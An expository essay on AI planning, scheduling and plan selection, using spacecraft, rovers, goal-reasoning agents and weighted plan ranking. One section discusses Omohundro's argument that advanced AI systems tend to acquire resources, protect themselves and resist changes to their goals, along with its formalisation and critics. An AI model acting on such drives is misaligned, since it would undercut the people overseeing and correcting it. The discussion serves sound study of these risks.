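# Planning, plan optimisation and scheduling in autonomous decision systems

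## What goals, plans and schedules are

Automated planning and scheduling is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine decides what to do over time. The machine has to decide what goal to pursue, which actions will achieve it, which of several workable plans is best, and when each action happens and with what equipment. Engineers have used automated planning and scheduling for spacecraft, robots, factories and telescopes, and any software that pursues a goal through a series of actions faces the same decisions. A person responsible for the system may want to approve or change one of these decisions without changing the others. Whether that is possible depends partly on how independent the decisions are.

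*Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, by Smith, Frank and Jónsson, describes a case that involves goals, plans and schedules. A hypothetical spacecraft is on its way to a distant planet. Between periods of thrust, it has windows of time in which it can turn to make observations or to communicate. It has many possible observations, each with a priority, and each requires a turn that may take up to 30 minutes. The instruments overlap in what they can do but point in different directions, so the choice of instrument affects how far the craft must turn. Before using an instrument, the craft must turn to one of several targets to calibrate it, unless the previous observation used the same instrument. Turns burn limited fuel. Observations draw power, which the solar panels restore at a rate that depends on which way they face. The aim is to do as much science as possible in the time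 available. Smith, Frank and Jónsson, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, find the same problem in the Deep Space One probe, the Sojourner rover on Mars and the Hubble Space Telescope, and a similar one in the planning of maintenance work.

Goal choice means deciding which observations to attempt, and action choice means deciding to turn, calibrate and photograph. Many sequences of turns and exposures would work, and plan selection means picking the one that returns the most science. Scheduling means fixing the minute each turn begins and making sure that the power lasts.

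Choosing a camera involves both scheduling and planning. Assigning equipment is normally a scheduler's job, but a different camera may need a calibration that the first one did not, and that calibration needs a separate turn, so the choice can also change which actions the craft performs.

### The terms

A goal is a condition for the system to bring about or maintain. Suppose the craft's only goal is to have an image of an asteroid that Smith and colleagues label A37. The craft starts out pointing at Earth, with one camera switched on but not yet calibrated. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso use "action" to mean something an agent does to change its environment or its own state. Smith and colleagues derive a plan with four actions: turn to a calibration target called T17, calibrate the camera, turn to A37, and take the image. Having a calibrated camera is only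 a subgoal here, a condition that matters because a later action requires it.

A plan is a set of actions with an order among them. The order may be total, as in this case, or partial, which leaves some actions free to go in either order. A plan is valid if it reaches its goals from the starting state when the model of the world is right. Elsewhere in the paper, for example, the camera has a sticky shutter that sometimes fails to open. A plan based on a model that omits this fault could be valid under that model and still produce no image.

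The four steps do not specify times. Scheduling assigns start times and resources to actions already chosen. In an invented example, the turn to T17 takes 20 minutes, the calibration takes 5, the turn to A37 takes 30 and the exposure takes 10, within a window from 14:00 to 15:30. One possible schedule starts the actions at 14:00, 14:20, 14:25 and 14:55, and ends at 15:05. Its makespan, the time from the start of the first action to the end of the last, is 65 minutes. The whole sequence could start up to 25 minutes later and still fit the window, so one plan can have many schedules.

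If a second calibration target lay closer to A37, the craft would have a second valid plan with shorter turns. To choose between the plans, it needs an objective function, a rule that scores plans or schedules. Plan optimisation is finding or selecting the valid plan with the best score. A crude objective function would add up the priorities of the observations completed. Another might also subtract a penalty for fuel use, and could rank the same two plans in the opposite order. Unlike a goal such as having the image of A37, which is either met or not, an objective function can measure degrees of success, such as the amount of scientific return.

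A resource is something limited that actions need, though some writers use the word more narrowly. *Scheduling*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, covers both reusable resources, such as machines, docks and helicopters, which become available again when the action ends, and consumable ones, such as petrol, electricity and computing time. Smith and colleagues use the word only for things like cameras, which an action occupies but does not otherwise affect, and treat fuel separately as a "metric quantity". The broader definition is more convenient for working out what can run out or block an action, and it includes the spacecraft's camera, fuel and power.

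Execution is carrying out the scheduled actions in the world. In most systems of any complexity, some decisions are still made during execution. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to bring an object to another room. Its plan contains the step "open door", but the robot must reach the door before it can perceive what kind it is and work out how to grasp, turn and pull. Their diagram shows planning and acting as separate components, but they warn that this is an oversimplification because deliberation happens at several levels and continues while the robot acts.

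### Where the sources draw the line

Bäckström (1998), in *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans*, has the crispest version of the distinction. A plan specifies which actions to do and in which order, and a schedule gives each of those actions an exact release time while respecting the order. Scheduling can then follow planning as a post-processing step, at least in principle. (Engineers often find that it can't in practice, for reasons that have to do with what the planner doesn't know.)

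Smith and colleagues define planning far more broadly, as formulating a course of action to achieve some objective. The objective can be a set of goals, an abstract task or the best value of an objective function. They explicitly include motion planning, production planning and scheduling. On that definition scheduling is one kind of planning, so it makes little sense to ask where planning stops and scheduling begins.

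But they complain that people in AI commonly treat scheduling as planning with the actions already chosen and only a feasible order left to find, and they call this "an unfortunate trivialization". Two standard textbooks in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex operations, instead define scheduling as assigning limited resources to tasks over time to optimise one or more objectives. It is often easy to find a feasible schedule by spreading the tasks over a long period, but hard to find a good one. Schedulers can also choose between actions, such as drilling or punching a hole on different machines at different costs.

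Smith and colleagues distinguish planning from scheduling by the structure of the choices. A scheduling problem comes with a given set of tasks, some of which may be optional, and a small, fixed set of options. In a planning problem, one choice opens up further choices, which interact, and usually nobody knows in advance how many actions the objective will take. This seems to be the better explanation of why the two problems call for different methods, but it is less useful for labelling individual decisions because it makes the distinction a matter of degree. Choosing a camera looks like scheduling when every camera is ready for use, and like planning when each choice brings its own calibrations and turns.

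Researchers also disagree about whether ordering the actions belongs to planning or scheduling. Bäckström makes order part of the plan, while the view that Smith and colleagues criticise treats scheduling as nothing but ordering. Some of the order is fixed by causes. In Bäckström's example of a toy-car factory, the tyres must be inflated before the wheels are fitted, and scheduling can't change that. But the top and the wheels can be fitted in either order, though not at the same time. Both orders produce a car, but one finishes much sooner. Choosing between them takes knowledge of causes, which planners have, and of durations, which schedulers have. Bäckström puts such problems in a "grey zone" between the two fields. Order belongs in the plan when it follows from what each action requires. When either order would work and only time or equipment is at stake, whether some part of the system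 has both kinds of knowledge matters more than whether the choice is called planning or scheduling.

Sources differ on what "planning" covers and what "how" means. In a popular shorthand, used in the Edinburgh notes, planning is deciding what to do and scheduling is deciding how and when. Ghallab and colleagues define planning as choosing and organising the actions that can achieve a given objective, and they treat how to perform each action largely as a matter for acting. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes control software for NASA's Deep Space One. Ground operators decide what the spacecraft should be doing and the software decides how, which includes choosing, timing and executing the actions. The paper also describes traditional deep-space operations, where "mission planning" means trading off competing science opportunities and settling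 which investigations happen when. The commands come afterwards, in "sequence development", so "planning" in this sense covers the goals and some of the timing but leaves out most of the actions.

### Where the goals come from

In classical planning, the form of the problem that AI researchers have studied most, somebody gives the planner a list of goal conditions, and it looks for actions that make them all true. In the version that Smith and colleagues describe, goals can only be conditions to attain. They can't require a condition to hold throughout the plan or to become true by a deadline, and any plan that works is good enough. The spacecraft doesn't fit this form because it has more things worth observing than time to observe them. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, lists "an end to aim at" among the things deliberation implies, along with a representation of the problem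 and a solver, which leaves open who or what provides the end.

Designs for whole autonomous systems tend to treat choosing goals as a separate function from planning. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) divides autonomy into five functions: perception, building a model of the environment (called reflection), goal management, planning and self-adaptation. Goal management chooses goals that suit the current situation, and planning works out how to achieve them. On this account, a thermostat is automated but not autonomous, partly because a simple controller with a fixed set of goals makes all its decisions. The preface to *Automated Planning and Acting* also lists reasoning about one's goals as a kind of deliberation distinct from planning, though the book does not concentrate on it.

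A component that "chooses goals" may only select from goals that were set elsewhere. In Sifakis's design, the designers supply the list of goals beforehand as part of the system's knowledge, and the component selects from it. His chess-playing robot picks among strategies that each correspond to a subgoal, while the rules of the game determine what counts as winning. The Deep Space One software had a component called the Mission Manager, which decided little of what the craft would pursue. It mostly stored goals and handed over those that might fall within the next planning period. Operators on the ground could add, change or delete goals. The onboard navigation software also generated goals, such as how long to thrust, and the planner had to work out which goals fitted the fuel budget in each period.

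"Planning" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, it means choosing actions and their order to reach goals that something else has supplied. In the wide sense, it also includes choosing the goals. Describing a system as one that "only plans" therefore gives it a fairly modest role if the narrow sense is meant, but conveys almost nothing about the limits of its role if the wide sense is meant.

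### Three meanings of "separate"

The claim that a system keeps these decisions separate might mean that they answer different questions, such as which actions to take and when to take them. It might also mean that different components make the decisions, with one passing its output to the next, or that different parties have authority over them, with one settling the goals, for example, and another the schedule. None of these meanings implies another, though people easily infer one from another.

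A system can decide which actions to take and when each one begins without having a separate component for each question. O-Plan, a planning system from around 1990, combined planning and scheduling in this way. Bäckström reports a remark by Brian Drabble that observers often have great trouble telling whether O-Plan is planning or scheduling at a given moment, and that the system clearly works, though why it works is much less clear. The remark comes from a personal communication in 1997 and is one informed person's impression, not a measurement. A reader could still distinguish the actions in a finished O-Plan schedule from their start times, but could not easily find a moment when the program had determined one and not yet the other. Bäckström concludes that the two problems differ enough in character to be worth studying separately, and that doing so helps in understanding systems that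 combine them.

The Deep Space One software, called the Remote Agent, shows that dividing a system into components does not necessarily divide authority among them. Besides the Mission Manager, it had a Planner/Scheduler, which produced the plan, and an Executive, which turned the plan into commands. Pell and colleagues described the full design before launch, and the flight experiment was to use only part of it. In the mode they call full autonomy, the operators supplied high-level goals and the Remote Agent had authority over everything below them. If a valve on the primary fuel line stuck shut, the Executive could open the secondary line without asking. If that sort of repair failed, it could request a new plan from the Planner/Scheduler, and no person had the right to block the exchange between the two programs.

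The operators could take that authority back without rebuilding or reconfiguring anything. The more detail they sent to the spacecraft about how to achieve a goal, the less the software had to decide, and they could vary the level of detail from one activity to the next. They could also insert a specific low-level activity into the stored mission profile. The Planner/Scheduler would then treat it as another goal, check it against its model of the spacecraft, and add any missing supporting actions.

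## Choosing goals and the actions that reach them

The Deep Space One planner could add the supporting actions that a new activity needed because its model described what each action requires and what it changes. Classical planning uses the simplest model of this kind. A problem consists of an initial state (the facts true at the start), a set of goals and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

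Smith and colleagues write the asteroid problem in STRIPS, a standard notation for such actions. With a single camera, their three types of action amount to this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to X | The craft points somewhere other than X | The craft points at X and no longer at the old target |
| Calibrate the camera | The camera is on, and the craft points at a calibration target | The camera's status changes from "on" to "calibrated" |
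| Take an image of X | The camera is calibrated, and the craft points at X | An image of X exists |

As before, the craft starts out pointing at Earth with its camera on, T17 is the calibration target, and the goal is an image of A37. Anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same, so the description of a turn doesn't need to mention the camera. Unlike a real spacecraft's actions, those in the model take no time, use no fuel and always succeed.

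### Searching forwards and backwards

Forward search starts from the initial state, applies an action whose preconditions hold, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches the goals. Suppose the only directions are Earth, T17 and A37. The craft can't calibrate yet, because Earth isn't a calibration target, and it can't take an image with an uncalibrated camera. It can only turn to T17 or A37. If it turns to T17, it can calibrate. It could then turn back to Earth, turn to A37, or photograph T17, which would be useless. Turning to A37 and taking the image completes a plan of four actions.

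If the planner tries A37 first, the craft can do nothing there except turn away again. It could still go on to T17, calibrate and come back, and a planner that accepts any valid plan might return this five-action one. The basic procedure does not favour actions that are relevant to the goal. This hardly matters with three directions, but Smith and colleagues point out that a real craft has many instruments, switches and valves and can turn in infinitely many directions. Forward search then needs strong heuristics, or rules of thumb about which branches to try.

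Backward search starts from the goal. Only one action produces an image of A37, so the planner adds that action to the plan and replaces the goal with the action's preconditions. These subgoals are a calibrated camera and a craft that points at A37. The planner adds a calibration action to achieve the first. Calibration requires the camera to be on, which it already is, and the craft to point at T17, which becomes another subgoal. The planner then adds a separate turn for each of the two pointing subgoals and has all four actions.

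The planner still has to order these actions, because the craft can't point at T17 and A37 at once. Many backward planners keep a causal link for each subgoal. The link records which action achieves the subgoal, which action needs it, and what must stay true in between. Turning to A37 would break the link between the turn to T17 and the calibration, so it must happen before that turn or after the calibration. Turning to T17 would break the link between the turn to A37 and the image, so it must happen before the turn to A37 or after the image. It can't happen after the image, because the image needs the calibration, which needs the turn to T17. The craft must therefore turn to T17, calibrate, turn to A37 and then take the image.

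Backward search considers fewer irrelevant actions, but it requires more bookkeeping and just as much guidance. Smith and colleagues reported in 1999 that, without good guidance, such planners could generally solve only problems that needed about a dozen actions. Graphplan, which Blum and Furst introduced in 1995, raised this to nearly 50 by ruling out impossible combinations before searching. It works out which facts could hold after each step, and which pairs of facts can't hold together. In the asteroid problem, after two steps the camera could be calibrated or the craft could be pointing at A37, but not both, because calibration happens at T17. Both could be true after three steps, so the image takes at least four, and Graphplan doesn't search for shorter plans.

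### When the goals do not all fit

A classical planner reports failure if it can't reach all of its goals together, even if it could easily reach most of them. Many missions have more goals than they can achieve. Space telescopes, for example, receive far more requests than they can accommodate, and in each command cycle a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks that interest geologists. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, calls these over-subscription problems. Each goal has a value, and the planner has to choose which goals to achieve.

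A hypothetical spacecraft has 10 units of energy and three possible observations. A is worth 10 points and needs 7 units, B is worth 8 and needs 5, and C is worth 6 and needs 5. The best choice is B and C, which use all the energy and are worth 14 together. A is the most valuable single observation, but it leaves too little energy for either of the others. If someone raises A's value to 15, A alone becomes the best choice, and the planner drops B and C even though nobody decided to cancel them. The switch happens when A's value passes 14, the combined value of B and C, which doesn't appear in the list of values.

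Smith writes that most people have dealt with these problems greedily, by going through the observations in order of priority and keeping each one that still fits. In the example, this method would take A and stop at 10 points. It can work reasonably well for a satellite that hardly needs to turn between observations, because the resources each observation uses don't depend on the order, but the order matters a great deal for a rover.

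In Smith's example, a rover has 8 units of energy and three possible goals, which are a sample at rock 1, an image at rock 1 and an image at rock 2. Driving to rock 1 uses 4 units, taking the sample uses 3, and taking an image at either rock uses 1. Rock 2 is also 4 units from the starting point, but only 2 from rock 1. The rover can achieve two goals with exactly 8 units, either by taking both the sample and the image at rock 1 or by taking an image at each rock, because it only has to drive to rock 1 once. The choice between these plans depends on the relative value of samples and images. If the planner calculates the energy for each goal separately, the sample needs 7 units and each image needs 5, so the rover seems able to achieve only one goal.

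A planner can't tell what resources a set of goals will require until it has some idea of how to reach them. Smith's method makes a rough estimate using the orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a network of cities. For a rover, the rocks and experiments become cities, and their scientific values become prizes. The solution suggests which experiments to do and in what order, and an ordinary planner then works out the actions. The suggestion may be wrong, for example if it counts arm deployment separately for sampling and close-up imaging, which can share that step. As one remedy, Smith proposes putting the actual resource requirements back into the orienteering problem and solving it again, so that the choice of goals also depends on the actions. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith argues more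 broadly that planning for missions such as the Mars Exploration Rovers is part of a process that begins before the goals are settled.

A related version of the problem puts costs and values on the same scale and subtracts cost from value. Van den Briel and colleagues (2004) call this net benefit in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*. If a unit of energy costs 1.3 points, observation C costs 6.5 points and is worth 6, so the planner would skip it even with energy to spare. *Oversubscription Planning* (2014) gives an efficient way to translate oversubscription problems into the ordinary question of whether a plan exists, so choosing goals in this way doesn't require a fundamentally different kind of planner.

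### Forming a new goal

An oversubscription planner chooses from a supplied list of goals, whereas a system that uses goal reasoning can add to the list while it is running. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) defines goal reasoning as a process in which agents continually reason about the goals they are pursuing and may change them. Aha considers it most useful when the operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can specify in advance the right goal for each possible situation.

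*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the best-known model of goal reasoning. The planner produces a plan and predicts what should be true after each action. The system compares these predictions with its observations and looks for an explanation when they differ. The explanation may lead it to form a new goal, and a goal manager then decides which pending goals to pursue.

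Aha's group tried this on a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle whose goals were to reach a starting location, survey a region, and return to its launch point. The researchers simulated an unexpected surface vessel nearby. When the vehicle detected engine noise, it inferred that another vessel was in range but formed no new goal. When it detected active sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile and formed a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. Once the pings stopped, it resumed the survey. It responded appropriately in all 25 simulation trials and all six Chesapeake Bay trials, three of which included a hostile vessel.

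This is fairly weak evidence that the vehicle could choose its own goals. The researchers had already decided that it should retreat in response to a ping, and they had written the rules that turned situations into goals with priorities. The vehicle did have to infer from sensor readings its plan hadn't predicted that a rule applied, then set its survey aside and return to it later.

A surprise doesn't always require a new goal. The group also built a system that controls uncrewed aircraft in simulated air combat. For some surprises, it first looks for another plan that would achieve its current goal, and keeps the goal if it finds one. In 200 simulated battles, this system beat an existing program, written with the help of former fighter pilots, 165 times and lost 5 times. It beat a version of itself with simplified components by only 127 to 50. The smaller margin suggests that a good part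 of the system's advantage may have come from something other than goal reasoning, such as its library of tactics.

In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml (2017) doubt that goal reasoning needs a separate component. In one of their tests, a simulated harvester earns 50 points for each delivery of food and loses 1 for each move. It set out for some food in a corner, found that obstacles blocked every path, and went to get other food instead. It had no rule for abandoning goals. It switched because no plan for fetching the unreachable food could improve its score.

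McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, extended this to a navy ship that protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines. The designers set penalties of 1 for each move, 10 for a hit on the navy ship, 40 for its loss, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for its loss. Before each move, the program generates 30 versions of the world that fit its observations, with the submarines in different places. For each possible move, it calculates the lowest total penalty achievable in each version over the next few steps, then makes the move with the lowest average. In 200 random worlds, it did better than ships that stood still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route, or patrolled and went to help a nearby cargo ship after an attack. A version of the program that could see all the submarines did better still. The program also started patrolling without being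 given that goal.

Molineaux and colleagues concluded that every component of their agent was necessary, including the one that managed goals. McKenney and Ruml reply that removing an engine's carburettor stops it working but doesn't prove that engines need carburettors, because fuel injection might work better. This seems right as an objection to the claim of necessity, but it doesn't establish that a planner alone is the better design. McKenney and Ruml's experiment didn't include the goal-driven agent, only simpler strategies like the ones Molineaux and colleagues used for comparison.

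The program contains no goal of patrolling that anyone could inspect or delete, though an observer might say the ship had adopted one. The human decisions are in the costs. With one step left and one ship certain to sink, the program would sacrifice the navy ship, because losing it has a cost of 40 and losing the other ship has a cost of 80.

### Is a subgoal a goal?

What counts as a goal depends partly on the level of planning. In a backward search, adopting "obtain more fuel" because a later manoeuvre needs it looks like choosing a goal. The algorithm that Smith and colleagues describe keeps a single list of goals. When it finds an action that achieves one, it replaces that goal with the action's preconditions and treats them in the same way as the original goals. Paredes and Ruml describe a similar arrangement for planners that work at different levels. A high-level plan might include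 "rescue survivors" as an action, and the planner below would receive it as a goal.

When a planner obtains fuel because a manoeuvre requires it, the fuel is a means rather than a goal. A causal link records that the fuel is for the manoeuvre, so if someone cancels the manoeuvre, the planner should drop the fuel subgoal too. A system that kept collecting fuel would be treating it as a goal in its own right. The manoeuvre also limits how much fuel the planner has reason to obtain. If it needs 12 units, 12 satisfy the precondition as well as 20 would.

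The choice of means can still matter to other people. The extra fuel might come from a reserve that another mission depends on, and the person who approved the manoeuvre may never have considered that. The planner won't avoid the reserve unless its model includes a rule against using it or a penalty for doing so.

The limit on the amount is much looser when a system maximises a score. In the example with three observations, 10 units of energy allow a score of 14. With 12 units, the craft could make observations A and B and score 18, and with 17 it could make all three and score 24. If the model included an action that obtained more energy without lowering the score, a planner maximising the score would use it. Energy beyond 17 units would not raise the score, because there would be nothing left to observe.

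### Why different goals may lead to the same subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will, among other things, tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and protect their goals from modification, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. He calls the tendencies "drives". They are subgoals that are useful for a wide range of final goals, so the argument does not require the systems to have emotions or instincts.

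Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible. A rational system maximises expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so it will try to gain resources unless something conflicts with that subgoal. His example is a robot that gets utility from winning as many chess games as possible against good players. It would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Because its utility function does not penalise crime, it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

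The argument depends on the phrase "as many as possible". A robot that only had to win one game would eventually run out of uses for money, although it might seek a great deal of computing power if each addition raised its chance of winning. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes this condition explicit by saying that the system should try to get more resources if they help it play better chess. The robot must also be able to act on the subgoal. The spacecraft planner can only combine turning, calibrating and photographing, so no objective function could lead it to rob a bank. The argument applies to systems that have a broad model of the world and a wide choice of actions.

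Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, express the argument mathematically. Their model universe has *n* separate regions, and region *i* is in some state *s<sub>i</sub>*. The agent's utility is a sum over the regions:

*U*(*s*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *U<sub>n</sub>*(*s<sub>n</sub>*)

At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, which determines what it can do in each. Its actions may consume or produce resources. It follows the feasible strategy that leads to the highest utility, which depends only on the final state.

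An agent can have a good reason to interfere with a region it is indifferent to. Suppose that *U<sub>i</sub>* has the same value whatever happens in region *i*. The agent may still be able to do something there that yields more resources than it uses, as solar panels can eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". They show that an agent with enough unused resources to begin with can add a cheap lunch to its strategy without lowering its utility, because the other regions lose nothing and region *i* contributes the same amount as before. The agent has a reason to do this if the new resources make a better action possible in another region, since a strategy that takes them then has higher utility.

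Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to answer several critics. Waser and Hall had argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems will tend to behave ethically. In the model, the agent trades only while trade gains it more than taking resources by force or other means. Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. The model's agent has no reason to leave humans alone unless its utility function values the state of the region they occupy, and one of the paper's examples suggests that even this might not protect the region. These replies are convincing for an agent that can find the best strategy without effort and knows exactly what every action will do. An agent that is uncertain of its strength, among others that could retaliate, might find cooperation the better choice for a long time.

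Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, interprets Omohundro as claiming that for goal-seeking systems the goals always justify the means. If his argument depends on that claim, the natural objection is that a system can have goals and also limits on how it pursues them. Some designs already include such limits. Sifakis divides an agent's goals into critical properties, which require that some condition is never violated, and best-effort properties, such as a good trade-off between performance and resource use.

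Omohundro's argument allows such limits, since the drives he describes operate only when nothing contradicts them, and he recommends both cooperative goals and legal enforcement. But he argues that a goal does not automatically include these limits. Classical planning partly supports him, because the planner may use any action on its list whose preconditions hold, and somebody has to exclude the unacceptable ones. That is harder when the system can also form new goals. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that an agent's goal changes will be consistent with the operator's intent, even in unpredicted situations.

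## Selecting the best plan among candidates

Clear goals and a list of forbidden actions can still leave a planner with many valid plans of differing quality, so checking validity is not enough to find the best one. In Bäckström's toy-car factory, for example, three versions of a plan are all valid but take different amounts of time. The first takes 29 units of time because its nine actions happen one after another. Removing unnecessary ordering lets some actions overlap and cuts the time to 25, and fitting the top before the wheels cuts it to 16.

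Ranking the versions takes an objective function, and the usual one in classical planning is total cost. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, give every action a cost of zero or more and define a plan's cost as the sum of the costs of its actions. If *P* is the set of valid plans and *C*(π) is the cost of plan π, the selection rule is

π<sub>best</sub> = arg min<sub>π ∈ *P*</sub> *C*(π)

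where "arg min" means the plan with the lowest cost, as opposed to the cost itself. The restriction to valid plans matters because doing nothing costs zero and would otherwise always win.

### Optimising during the search

A planner can apply the rule while it is still building plans. A\*, a standard search algorithm, scores each partial plan as *g* + *h*, where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come, and always extends the plan with the lowest score. If *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete plan to have the lowest score is the cheapest possible, because every unfinished alternative will cost at least as much. Branch and bound keeps the best complete plan found so far and discards any partial plan that can't beat it. For example, a planner that already has a plan costing 70 can discard a partial plan that has cost 50 and needs at least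 25 more.

Proving that no plan has a lower cost can take far longer than finding a good plan. LAMA, which won the 2008 international competition for planners that don't have to find the optimal plan, starts with a quick search for any plan. It then looks for better ones with weighted A\*, which multiplies *h* by a weight *w* of at least 1. Suppose one partial plan has cost 10 and needs an estimated 30 more, while a second has cost 35 and needs an estimated 10 more. With *w* = 1, their scores are 40 and 45, so the search extends the first, which has the lower estimated total cost. With *w* = 5, the scores are 160 and 85, so it extends the second, which looks closer to completion. LAMA repeats the search with lower and lower weights until it has exhausted the possibilities or someone interrupts it. A user who interrupts it gets the best plan found so far, but usually can't tell how much better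 the next one would have been.

The repeated searches greatly improved LAMA's plans, but Richter and Westphal found that taking action costs into account also did some harm. One of LAMA's two methods of estimating *h* did significantly worse when it considered different action costs than when it treated all actions as having the same cost. In some kinds of problem, a search that ignored cost solved far more cases. Finding a valid plan and finding a good one compete for the same computing time, so a planner that concentrates on low-cost plans may run out of time before it finds any plan.

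### Generating several plans and choosing later

A planner that optimises during the search normally returns only one plan, without the alternatives. Top-*k* planning instead returns the *k* lowest-cost plans. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) suggests using it in a generate-and-test approach, where the planner generates plans from a simplified model and a separate step checks each one against more complex requirements.

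The ten lowest-cost plans might differ only in the order of a few unrelated actions, leaving a person little to choose from. Diverse planning therefore requires larger differences between plans. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), the user's preferences are unknown, so the planner looks for *k* plans that are all at least a distance *d* apart, measured, for example, by comparing the actions they contain. A varied set is more likely to include something close to what the user wants. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) describes a two-stage approach that first generates many plans, then selects a varied subset within a cost limit. To generate many plans, a planner can find one, forbid it and search again.

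*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019) uses separate components to generate plans and choose among them. The design, from a NATO research group, is for software that would defend the computers on a military vehicle when no human expert can be reached. The Planning component generates possible plans and sends them one at a time to the Action Selection component, which decides what must be done. Action Selection ranks the plans by criteria such as cost, risk and how long they take to work. It can also request better options, remove steps that don't fit the situation, or add precautions.

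This division limits Action Selection's control over which plan is chosen. It can't choose a plan that Planning never proposes, and Planning may have to cut its search short because the number of possible futures grows exponentially. In an emergency, such as combat, Action Selection takes one of the first plans to arrive, so its choice depends largely on the order in which Planning generates them.

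### How the weights decide the winner

Ranking plans by several criteria requires a way to weigh the criteria against each other. In a hypothetical example, an observatory needs a new mirror from a factory, and its planning system has found three valid delivery plans. The system gives each plan one point for each day it takes, each £1,000 it costs and each percentage point of risk that the mirror will break. It then multiplies the points for each criterion by that criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

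| Plan | Days | Cost (£1,000s) | Risk of breakage (%) | Mostly time (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Equal weights | Mostly risk (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plane | 1 | 4 | 8 | **3.0** | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary lorry | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | **4.0** | 4.4 |
| Specialist carrier | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | **3.4** |

Each plan wins under one set of weights, so whoever sets the weights makes part of the decision, perhaps months before anyone knows what the options will be. Even equal weights involve a judgement, since here they treat a day's delay, £1,000 and a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of breakage as equally bad. Changing the units can also change which plan wins. If the system counted a point for every half percentage point of risk, the unweighted totals would be 21, 17 and 16, and the specialist carrier would win.

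Adding up weighted scores can also exclude a plan that nobody has rejected. Suppose a rail service takes 4.8 days, costs £5,200 and has a 4.8% risk of breakage. Someone might well want it because it is faster and safer than the lorry, but it scores worse than the average of the plane and the specialist carrier on every criterion, so one of those two will beat it whatever the weights. A firm limit, unlike a weight, cannot be offset by other criteria. If the observatory refuses any risk above 6%, it rules out the plane however urgent the delivery is.

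In the design by Kott and colleagues, the priority of each goal can change during a mission. In one example, a parked vehicle faces a familiar attack that will probably do no harm. The most important goal is to identify the attacker, so the agent plants a fake password file to see whether anyone opens it. In another, a system file has changed unexpectedly and the vehicle may be in combat, so the agent chooses a short plan to restore the file from a backup. The person who wrote the rule that changes the priorities has made part of each decision, and the vehicle's commander might agree with both choices without ever having seen that rule.

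### The optimiser's curse

The mirror example treats the figures for time, cost and risk as correct, but real planners work with estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the plan with the best estimate tends to disappoint. Its actual value tends to be lower than estimated or, when plans are compared by cost, its actual cost tends to be higher.

The argument assumes that each plan *i* has a true value *v<sub>i</sub>* and an estimate *e<sub>i</sub>* that contains some error. It also assumes that the estimates are unbiased, so if someone repeated the analysis many times, the average estimate for each plan would equal its true value. If the planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will, on average, be at least as high as the plan's true value, and usually higher.

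Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *w* be the plan that wins and *b* the plan that is really best. Then

*e<sub>w</sub>* − *v<sub>w</sub>* ≥ *e<sub>w</sub>* − *v<sub>b</sub>* ≥ *e<sub>b</sub>* − *v<sub>b</sub>*

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than *b*, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than *w*. The last quantity is the error in the estimate of *b*, which averages zero because *b* is the best plan regardless of its estimate. The winner's average error therefore can't be below zero.

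The overestimate can be large. If all the plans have the same true value and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two plans, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten, according to figures that Ben-Haim reproduces from the original paper. The same calculation gives about 2.5 with a hundred plans. In this case, a longer search raises the winner's estimated value without improving its true value.

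The planner overestimates the chosen plan's value most when all the candidates have equal true values. If one plan is clearly better than the rest, the planner will usually choose it on merit, and its estimate is unbiased, so the average overestimate is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction that this reduction is less than the original paper had shown. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, though the planner still picks the best plan 73% of the time. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21.

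Despite the curse, the plan with the highest estimate is the best bet if the estimates are all equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the plans. The inflated estimate causes problems when someone uses it to set a budget or to decide whether to go ahead at all.

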